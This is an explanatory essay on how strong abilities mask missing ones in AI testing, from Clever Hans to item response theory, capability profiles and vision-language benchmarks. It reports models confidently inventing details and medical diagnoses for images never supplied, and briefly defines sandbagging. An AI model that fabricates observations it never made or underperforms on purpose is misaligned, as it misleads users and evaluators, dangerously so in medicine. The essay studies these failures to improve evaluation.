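# How strong abilities hide missing ones when AI models are tested

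## What it means for one ability to stand in for another

Researchers judge AI models largely by tests, and most tests are named after an ability, such as mathematical reasoning or reading medical scans. A model can pass without that ability if another of its abilities produces the same answers. This is called compensation, and it doesn't imply any intent to deceive. The best-known case involved a horse and predates computing.

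In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans to visitors every day in a Berlin courtyard and charged nothing. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He gave the factors of 28, spelled German words using a numbered table of letters, told the time to the minute and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14. Fraud looked unlikely, since Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away. That September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched for tricks and found none.

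Oskar Pfungst, of the Psychological Institute in Berlin, settled the matter with experiments that varied whether the questioner knew the answer (*Clever Hans*, 1911). In one, Pfungst held up cards with numerals for Hans to tap out. The horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when only he could see the card, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen it too. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated the same problems with a questioner who knew the total, he got 29 of 31.

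So Hans was picking up some cue from the questioner, and Pfungst used blinders to test whether he had to see it. Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials (6%) in which he couldn't see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. In another 11 trials, Hans tore at his lines to get a look, so nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner.

In an earlier round with smaller blinders, it was doubtful in 39 of the 108 trials whether Hans could see anyone, and he got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if Hans was right a little over half the time without seeing anyone. The faulty blinders would then have wrongly supported the claim that the horse could think.

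Hans was responding to people's posture. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. Later, in the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's place and tapped while 25 people concentrated on numbers. All but two of them made the same sort of involuntary movement, which was seldom as large as a millimetre.

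Pfungst concluded that Hans saw small movements far better than the average person does, and the horse used this skill to read his questioners. His 98% score was accurate, but spectators wrongly inferred from it that he could do arithmetic. His mistakes also misled them, because he was often off by one and struggled with large numbers, as a weak pupil would. Those errors actually came from the questioner's wandering attention. When Hans failed with questioners who didn't know the answer, von Osten said the sensitive animal had noticed their ignorance and lost respect for them.

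### The terms

Hans's missing faculty was arithmetic. A missing faculty is an ability that a test is meant to measure and that the test-taker lacks or has only weakly. The head jerk was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but is not what the test is about. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a machine-learning system that sorted photographs of skin tumours partly by whether they included a ruler, because photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one. Researchers call this kind of success the Clever Hans effect, and *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) treats it as closely related to "shortcut learning".

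A prior is an expectation that a model learns from its training data and has before it processes a particular input. A model trained on a lot of text about bananas can answer that the banana in a photograph is yellow without using the photograph. A shortcut relies on something in the input, such as a ruler in the picture, whereas a prior is in the model and would be there even if the picture were blank.

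One remedy is to replace the single score with a capability profile, which lists a model's separate scores on several abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) built one from the abilities that psychologists measure in people, with ten broad abilities worth ten points each. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100 and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57; newer models have since replaced both. These totals hide large differences between abilities. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and for reading and writing, four for visual processing, and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues tested narrow abilities because a model might solve broader tasks through "compensatory strategies", and they called such workarounds "capability contortions". A profile helps only as far as each test measures the ability it names, since Hans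 would also have earned high marks for arithmetic, spelling and music.

### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, which is what the test-taker does and an examiner can score, from competence, which the examiner has to infer. Hans's score measured his performance, and people drew a conclusion about his competence from it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965 for knowledge of a language and its use, and Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a traveller who can find her way well or badly whether or not she has a map, so someone who sees her arrive can't tell whether she has one.

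A test-taker may pass without the competence, as Hans did, or fail despite having it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question, and a language model that cannot answer such a test in the required format but may still assign higher probability to the right completion. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists other reasons a model might perform below its competence, including limits on computation and task demands unrelated to the ability being tested. People may also dismiss a capacity out of prejudice, because the machine does not exercise it in a human way. Most of the trouble with compensation, however, comes from treating a pass as proof of competence.

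A test for competence needs more than a single score. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim of competence covers a whole family of problems that follow one rule, including larger versions and equivalent wordings. In their test, a model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and has to say whether one named person is in front of another. A second version rewords some of the statements ("Bob is behind Amy") but has the same answer. With 1,024 people in the line, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs it answered in a usable form.

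Even this test has a flaw, which the two researchers acknowledge. The question always concerns the people at the two ends of the line. Whoever stands at the front appears in just one statement, always as the person in front, so a model can find that statement and answer without following the chain. We can therefore conclude that a model that fails does not apply the rule reliably, but we can't tell how a model that passes got its answer.

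### Two parallels from the clinic

People compensate too, and clinicians have had to work out how to detect it. Livingston and Happé (2017), in *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, define compensation as whatever improves a person's outward behaviour while the underlying difficulty persists. They started from dyslexia, where the underlying difficulty is in processing the sounds of words and is fairly easy to measure. Some dyslexic adults read well enough to get through university, but their difficulty with sounds shows up on sensitive tasks such as naming pictures at speed, and time pressure slows their reading more than other people's. They seem to read by relying on context and the look of words instead.

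The same two researchers were mainly interested in autism and in theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people think and want. In *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018) tested 136 adolescents who were autistic or had milder autistic traits. They measured theory of mind by asking participants to describe cartoons in which one triangle tries to influence what another thinks. Trained observers separately rated the participants' social behaviour. Forty-two did poorly on the cartoon task but had good social ratings. The study gives an example of how this might work. Someone who cannot intuitively tell a lie from a joke can adopt the rule that a statement that is not literally true is probably a joke if the speaker is laughing.

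Dividing people at the middle of two scales will always produce some mismatched cases, and a single cartoon task is a noisy measure. The result is more than an artefact because the 42 differed from 40 participants who did about as poorly on the cartoons and also had poor social ratings. The 42 had higher IQs (95 against 86 on average) and better executive function, the skills used for planning and for switching between rules. Among participants with good theory of mind, those with good and poor social ratings showed no such difference. This is what one would expect if the 42 were using general intelligence where other people use intuition. Later evidence mostly supports this explanation. *Developmental Skills Moderate the Association Between Core Autism Features and Adaptive Behaviour* supports it in young children but notes an earlier study of nine-year-olds that does not fit it.

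People who rely on a substitute ability know its limits. Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019), in *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, collected written accounts from 136 adults, some diagnosed with autism and others who only reported social difficulties. These adults described preparing small talk in advance and learning rules for eye contact. The strategies were tiring and failed when a conversation moved fast or took an unexpected turn, so a calm, structured interview in a clinic is a particularly poor place to look for the difficulty. Livingston and Happé conclude more generally that no purely behavioural measure can detect compensation, because compensation is by definition a mismatch between behaviour and what underlies it.

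People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, but they maintain that they can see. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who could state his name, the hospital and the month, but did not blink when something moved toward his eyes. He reported seeing a white coat when staff showed him a pair of scissors. He also misnamed a watch, and when they corrected him, he insisted he was right. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects and gave a quick but wrong answer when asked about the doctor's tie.

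Nobody fully understands why this happens. Gabriel Anton, who described such patients in 1899, suggested that the damage cuts the speech areas off from the visual ones. On this view, the speech areas produce a made-up response when they receive no input. More recent accounts suggest that the brain fails to check what it sees against what it expected to see, so it does not register that something is missing. Ferreira and colleagues regard the false descriptions as confident errors rather than deliberate inventions.

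This is not strictly compensation, since the patients fail the test. But their answers show that a system can describe a scene fluently and specifically without receiving any information from it. Vision-language models (which take images as well as text) similarly sometimes describe images that nobody has supplied. An examiner who asked only about things that are easy to guess might also take a while to notice that anything was missing.

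### What compensation is not

Three other problems distort test scores and call for different remedies. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms and so scores too low, whereas compensation makes the score too high as a measure of the ability the test is named for. A model could sandbag on one test and compensate on another.

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. Testers can expose it by asking new questions of the same kind. New questions did not expose Hans, who could handle any sum a visitor thought up as long as the visitor knew the answer. Contamination can also lead to one ability standing in for another, as when a test asks for a derivation and the model recalls a leaked solution instead of reasoning.

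Compensation also differs from plain unreliability. Jiang and Zhai found that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model running with minimal reasoning, scored 70% on the original wordings of the ordering problem and 72% on the reworded ones. Those scores look steady, but the model got exactly one version right in a third of the pairs, and the gains and losses from rewording nearly cancelled out. Errors like these are scattered, whereas compensation fails wherever the substitute stops working. A horse that was merely bad at arithmetic would have done about equally badly whether or not the questioner had seen the card.

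A single experiment will not always separate the two. When the same problems used "left" and "right" instead of "front" and "behind", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original versions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Someone who looked only at accuracy could easily mistake this systematic lean towards "yes" for noise.

### How the models are trained

Von Osten taught Hans to watch people without meaning to. In Pfungst's reconstruction, he set out wooden pins or the balls of a counting frame, said the number words aloud, and gave the horse bread and carrots for stopping at the right tap, however it had arrived at the answer. The pins, balls and words kept changing, and only the teacher's small upward movement at the last tap stayed the same from lesson to lesson, so the horse learned to respond to that movement.

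Much the same holds for language models. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually follows more probable next time, and repeats this a vast number of times. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that such models also do mathematics and write code by predicting the next token. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on problems whose answers a computer can check. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the model is rewarded whether it derives that answer, recalls it or uses a pattern that happens to work.

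A vision-language model takes both images and text and answers in text. In a common design, a separate network called an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the tokens of the question. Developers often start with a language model already trained on text, then train the combined system to predict the words that go with each image.

Often the words in a caption can be predicted without the image. The usual training penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Suppose a caption is about a banana, and the text alone lets the model give "yellow" a probability of 0.9. The penalty is then about 0.105, and using the image can reduce it by at most that amount, to zero, if the model becomes completely certain. If the text alone gave the correct word a probability of only 0.1,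 using the image could reduce the penalty by up to 2.3, about twenty-two times as much. Training therefore encourages a model to use the image most when the text is a poor guide to the next word, and very little for words as predictable as "yellow" in a caption about a banana.

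## How a test score mixes several abilities

Training can therefore leave a vision-language model good at language but poor at vision. Whether a test reveals this weakness depends on how its questions combine the two abilities. Psychologists worked out formulas for such combinations decades ago, for human tests.

The formulas belong to item response theory, a family of statistical models that examiners use for large tests such as TOEFL, an English exam. An item is a single question. The theory gives each test-taker a probability of answering it correctly, which depends on the test-taker's ability, x, and the item's difficulty, b:

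P = s(a(x − b))

Here s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. The weight a sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. Nobody observes x, a or b directly, so a program estimates them together from a table of who got which items right.

This version has room for only one ability. For items that draw on two, psychologists have a compensatory form, which adds the abilities together before applying the logistic function:

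P = s(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ − b)

They also have a non-compensatory form, which works out a probability for each ability and multiplies the two:

P = s(x₁ − b₁) · s(x₂ − b₂)

Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A pupil who understands only fractions or only equations will fail, so the product fits better. The sum fits better when either of two abilities is enough, as it would be for naming the colour of a banana in a photograph.

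### A worked example

Suppose model A has a language ability of 3 and a vision ability of −1, while model B has an ability of 1 in both. All the weights are 1 and all the difficulties are 0.

| Type of item | Model A (3, −1) | Model B (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | s(2) = 0.88 | s(2) = 0.88 |
| Non-compensatory | 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.26 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 |

On compensatory items the two models are indistinguishable. On non-compensatory items B succeeds about twice as often.

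Raising A's language from 3 to 4 lifts its result on the compensatory item from 0.88 to 0.95, but its result on the non-compensatory item stays at about 0.26. Better language alone could never raise that result above 0.27, because A's weak vision caps the product.

Real benchmarks probably contain both kinds of items, and a minority of non-compensatory ones is easy to miss. If nine in ten items were compensatory, A would score 82% overall and B 85%, which most leaderboard readers would call a near tie.

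### Which items separate the two abilities

With equal weights, the compensatory formula contains the two abilities only as the sum x₁ + x₂, so harder questions cannot separate A from B. At a difficulty of 3, both drop to 0.27. A model with a language ability of 10 and a vision ability of −8 would match them at every difficulty. A thousand such items would measure the sum very precisely but would not show how it divides between language and vision.

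Items that weight the two abilities in different proportions do provide that information. Under the formula, the log-odds of a right answer, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ − b, so two such items give two equations for the two unknown abilities. Model A's log-odds are 2 on an item that weights both abilities equally and −1 on an item that depends on vision alone. Its vision must therefore be −1 and its language 3.

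To tell A and B apart with a practical number of items, the weights have to differ by a lot. Suppose an examiner uses items with weights of 1.1 for language and 0.9 for vision. A gets 92% right and B 88%, and the examiner would need about 560 items for that gap to be twice its likely sampling error. With items that depend on vision alone, A gets 27% and B 73%, and eight items would be enough. *A Multidimensional IRT Approach for Dynamically Monitoring Ability Growth* similarly distinguishes tests in which a single item can involve several abilities from tests in which each item measures just one.

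An item depends on vision alone if its wording gives no help with the answer, which is different from having simple wording. On a compensatory item, wording that makes the answer easier to guess just lowers the difficulty for everyone. Simple wording does isolate vision on a non-compensatory item. If the language difficulty falls to −5, both models have almost no trouble with the words, and they score 0.27 and 0.73. An ordinary non-compensatory item shows that A has a weakness but not which ability is weak, since a model with vision 3 and language −1 would also score 0.26.

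A good overall fit does not show which formula a benchmark follows. Tamano and colleagues review simulations in which researchers generated answers with the non-compensatory formula and then fitted both formulas to them. The two formulas had very similar average errors, especially when the two skills were strongly correlated. But the compensatory formula made large errors for test-takers who were strong in one skill and weak in the other, and it substantially underestimated their stronger skill. According to Tamano and colleagues, this happens because the fitted formula predicts that such people will usually pass. They usually fail, so the program lowers its estimates of their abilities, and it lowers the stronger one most.

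The wrong formula can fit a population of models well on average and still misdescribe those with the most uneven abilities. It would make model A's strong language ability look weaker than it is.

### The jaggedness index

A capability profile avoids this problem and can also show how uneven a model is. Researchers call a model jagged when its abilities are uneven compared with those of a human reference group. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure jaggedness.

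They calculate a z-score for each task by subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. A z-score of 2 means the model is two standard deviations above the average person in the reference group. They then clip the z-scores to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one superhuman result cannot outweigh the rest. The list of clipped scores is the jaggedness profile, and its standard deviation is the jaggedness index, J. A model with the same z-score on every task has a J of 0. If the abilities in the worked example were z-scores, A would have a J of 2 and B a J of 0, although their averages are the same.

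They illustrate this with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another.

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
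| Average z-score | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

By these figures, the newer model is better and more even, mainly because it caught up on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues use this example to demonstrate the method and do not endorse the two tests. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores.

J also depends heavily on the comparison group. The mathematics baseline comes from people who sit a hard competition, while the puzzle baseline is meant to represent people in general. Against ordinary adults, both Geminis would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and J would then be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. Because of clipping, gains in a model's best subject stop counting once it reaches the cap there, so the model can only become smoother as its weak subjects improve.

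Morris and colleagues label the ARC-AGI-1 result "visual reasoning", which may be wrong. People solve the puzzles by looking at coloured squares, but a tester can also write each grid as rows of digits, one per colour, so that a language model can work on it without an image. Morris and colleagues do not state which version the Gemini models received. If it was digits, the profile contains a case of compensation, because the models earned their visual reasoning score by reasoning about text. The rise from 41% to 75% would then not show that the models had become better at seeing. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the same family of puzzles as reasoning rather than vision.

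### Adding up ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, the source of the capability profile for GPT-4 and GPT-5, takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory from about a century of statistical studies of how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand with whatever tests are best at the time, but two graders may reach different scores.

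| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. Hendrycks and colleagues list no newer models on their project page.

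This total is a sum with equal weights, so strong abilities can hide weak ones, as they can in the compensatory item. A model with 5.7 points for every ability would also score 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a mind is limited by its weakest parts, like an engine with defective components. They point out that a model scoring 90% overall but nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the profile with it, but most people who quote the work will probably still quote the total.

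Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the total by changing the kind of average. The generalised mean of n scores is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean (p = 0, which needs its own formula) of 30 and a harmonic mean (p = −1) of 18. Two scores of 50 give 50 for any p. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

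These figures show the imbalance, but they are less reliable than they seem. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, which makes its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny constant and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Since the formula takes the tenth root of the product of ten scores, a constant a hundred times larger, though still tiny, would have raised that to about 25%. The combined 24% partly depends on the same arbitrary choice. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

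Jobs also require different abilities, so no single way of combining them is correct for every job. A fixed average of either kind ignores these differences. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory doesn't matter on a self-contained mathematics problem, which requires none, but it may matter more than all the other scores on a project that lasts for weeks.

### Recovering abilities from benchmark results

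Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists check it partly through correlations. Two tests of mathematical reasoning should rank test-takers similarly, and their scores should correlate more with each other than with scores on a history quiz. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls for both checks on AI benchmarks and argues that averaging several benchmarks cannot replace them.

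The usual tool is factor analysis, which assumes that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, or factors, plus an error specific to that benchmark. A program then finds the factors and weights that best reproduce the correlations between scores. With language models, this tends to produce one large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

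Larger models trained on more data tend to do better at everything, so their scores rise together even if the underlying abilities are quite separate. This correlation therefore does not show that models have one general ability, or that the worry about missing faculties is overblown. If vision were always exactly 4 points below language, as it is in model A, every model would have the same imbalance. Language and vision scores would be perfectly correlated, and no statistical method could separate the two abilities using the scores alone.

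An ability that every model lacks is even harder to find with factor analysis, which works on differences between models. If they all score zero, there are no differences to analyse. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. A factor analysis of models like these could explain nearly all the variation in their scores without showing that they lack this ability.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to remove the effect of model size. The data covered 4,395 openly available models and 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the puzzles shared. Models with more weights scored higher on it, and size alone accounted for 47% of the differences between models. Kearns concluded that this supposed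 general ability was largely a proxy for size.

Kearns then built a model that included size explicitly and let scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve instead of a straight line. This model had three sizeable factors instead of one dominant one, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The three factors look like plausible abilities. One is strongest on puzzles that involve counting and simple parsing, another on sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes, and the third on keeping track of objects through several steps.

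However, the thesis also reports a version that used the logistic curve and left size out. Its main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. So the curve seems to have broken up the general factor, and accounting for size had little to do with it. The three new factors still rise with size. Kearns also tested whether they could predict results on a kind of puzzle left out of the analysis. They did better than an earlier method on 12 of the 19 kinds, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

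Kearns also argues that researchers cannot simply apply a theory of human abilities to language models, which is a problem for the AGI definition. Kearns cites an earlier study in which researchers sorted benchmark tasks by the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities and could not get an acceptable fit using data from 591 models. This result is not decisive, because nobody had designed the tasks to measure these abilities separately. The ten headings in the AGI definition are still a reasonable checklist of what people can do, but there is not yet good evidence that models' abilities divide in the same way.

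Correlations between finished scores don't settle which abilities produced them, so other researchers change the questions and watch how the answers change. In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) gave 24 vision-language models each question in four forms: complete, without the image, without the text, and with neither, which left only the instructions or the answer options. They then used an extended item response model to divide each model's ability into a general part, an image part, a text part and a part for combining image and text.

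On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, the best model scored high on combining image and text. The second and third models ranked there mostly because of their ability with text. An ordinary leaderboard would have shown three strong models but not this difference between them.

One reason for caution is that the method adds the parts together, so it assumes the compensatory form from the start. The published formula for its main version also has a minus sign in front of the image, text and combining abilities, which would make a more able model more likely to fail. This is probably a misprint, but the ranking of abilities depends on the sign. Uebayashi and colleagues also showed that small sets of questions chosen by their methods could reproduce the models' ranking on the full benchmark, even after they had mixed in an equal number of spoiled questions. Matching that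 ranking is a poor test, because they consider the full benchmarks unreliable when so many questions need only the image or only the text.

A comparison with people went less well. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without the image or the text. On SEED-Bench, which tests general understanding of images, the questions that the method rated as needing both tended somewhat to be the ones where people needed both (a correlation of 0.35). The correlation was close to zero on MMMU and slightly negative on MathVista, which consists of mathematics problems with figures. But the workers found those two benchmarks very hard, which makes them a weak standard for comparison. Even with both the image and the text, they got only 41% right on MMMU and 23% on MathVista, while the models got 52% on each.

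Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, provided a better check. They kept only questions that people could solve and had annotators label 3,000 of them by what a person needs to answer: the image, the text, either one, or both. For example, a question that asks for the capital of Wyoming beside a map with Wyoming highlighted counts as "either one". The method of Uebayashi and colleagues matched the annotators' labels on 56% of questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A new method, which also estimates from the question itself where the relevant information lies, matched 61%.

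That is well above chance but still wrong for about two questions in five. Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, since what a person can answer from the text alone depends on what that person knows. The rest arises because these methods infer what a question requires from how a particular group of models responds to it, so weaknesses that the models share distort the result. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that if the models read molecular diagrams poorly, the method can overstate how much a question depends on using the image and the text together.

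## Language and world knowledge in place of sight

The text that comes with a picture can give away the answer to a question about it. Suppose a test includes a chest X-ray and asks what the arrow marks in a 64-year-old smoker who has been coughing up blood. The options are a lung tumour, a pacemaker, a swallowed coin and a normal rib. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Test writers rarely draw arrows to normal ribs, and most people who swallow coins are children, which leaves two options. The smoking and the blood both suggest a tumour, so a model with ordinary medical knowledge might get questions like this right 90% of the time without the X-ray. Reading the X-ray could then raise its score by at most 10 percentage points.

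*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such questions are in 18 widely used image benchmarks. Five models from different companies answered every question eight times from the text alone. They were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% of the time on MMMU, the college-level benchmark from the previous section. Yuan and colleagues counted a question as solvable from the text if more than half of the 40 answers were right, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. By that standard, 9,465 of the 23,250 questions (40.7%) were solvable without the image. Luck explains little of this, since random guessing among four options would produce about 10 right answers in 40.

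Sometimes the clue is a habit of whoever wrote the test. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave a large Llama model a blank image and asked which colour stood for the television channel ITV4 in a graph. The model wrote that it had no key to the graph, but that ITV4 probably had a colour unlike the other channels'. It then chose teal, which was correct.

Researchers have known about the problem for about a decade. In 2017 Yash Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on VQA, a dataset of questions about images, could often answer from the question alone. They released a rebalanced version in which guessing "yes" or "no" was right less often. In 2018 Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues made the usual answers to each kind of question differ between training and testing, and models that had learned the usual answers in training did badly. Singla, Garg and colleagues recount this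 history in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) and find the same weakness in current models. Instead of rebalancing the answers, some later benchmark makers removed questions that text-only models could solve, as MMMU-Pro did with MMMU.

### Describing images that are not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested what current models do when the image is missing. They wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", with ten in each of 20 categories from medicine to street scenes. They sent the models these questions with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. The researchers counted a response that did neither as a mirage.

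All the models the researchers tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When they added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The invented details could be very specific. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified a missing tissue slide as kidney, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. Like the patients with Anton syndrome, the models gave no sign in their answers that they had received no image.

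Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any images, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model gave disease diagnoses more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers told the model that one image was attached, which imitates one kind of failed upload. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' ordinary chat apps than through the programming interfaces used in the study, at least when the message didn't mention an attachment.

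Training can change this behaviour a lot. When OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT‑5 (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). Yet GPT‑5 was also among the models that exceeded 60% in the Stanford study. The two teams used different questions and prompts, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. OpenAI's test also measures only whether a model admits that a chart is missing, which is a different skill from reading one that is there.

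### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six established benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. They define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images or frames. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

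MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, shows how the score works. GPT-5.1 got 456 questions right (43.8%) without the images and 61.5% right with them, so its mirage score is 43.8/61.5, or 71%.

That overstates how much ability survived, because it counts lucky guesses. The MicroVQA questions have five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 23.8 points above that level without images and 41.5 points above it with them, so it kept 57% of its above-chance accuracy. The overstatement is greater for yes/no questions, such as those the team used from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark. A model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 63% despite having kept no ability.

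The paper gives full counts for three of the models on three of the benchmarks. Each cell below shows accuracy without images, accuracy with images and the resulting mirage score.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8%, 61.5%: 71% | 44.9%, 63.5%: 71% | 32.1%, 68.8%: 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9%, 65.5%: 67% | 49.2%, 65.9%: 75% | 37.9%, 77.8%: 49% |
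| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 47.9%, 76.0%: 63% | 49.6%, 68.0%: 73% | 44.6%, 81.0%: 55% |

Without images, all three models scored at least 44% on MMMU-Pro, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%. These scores are striking because the benchmark's makers had already tried to remove questions that a model could solve from the text alone.

However, the counts conflict with Asadi and colleagues' statement that accuracy without images was larger than the gain from images in every pairing of model and benchmark. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added 36.7 points to a score of 32.1% on MicroVQA and 39.9 points to a score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts come from a later experiment in the same paper, so different runs might explain the conflict.

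Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. It may rely more on images than the other two models do. It may also have declined to answer more often without an image, which would count as an error.

### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. The makers of MicroVQA screened their questions this way. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. In MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

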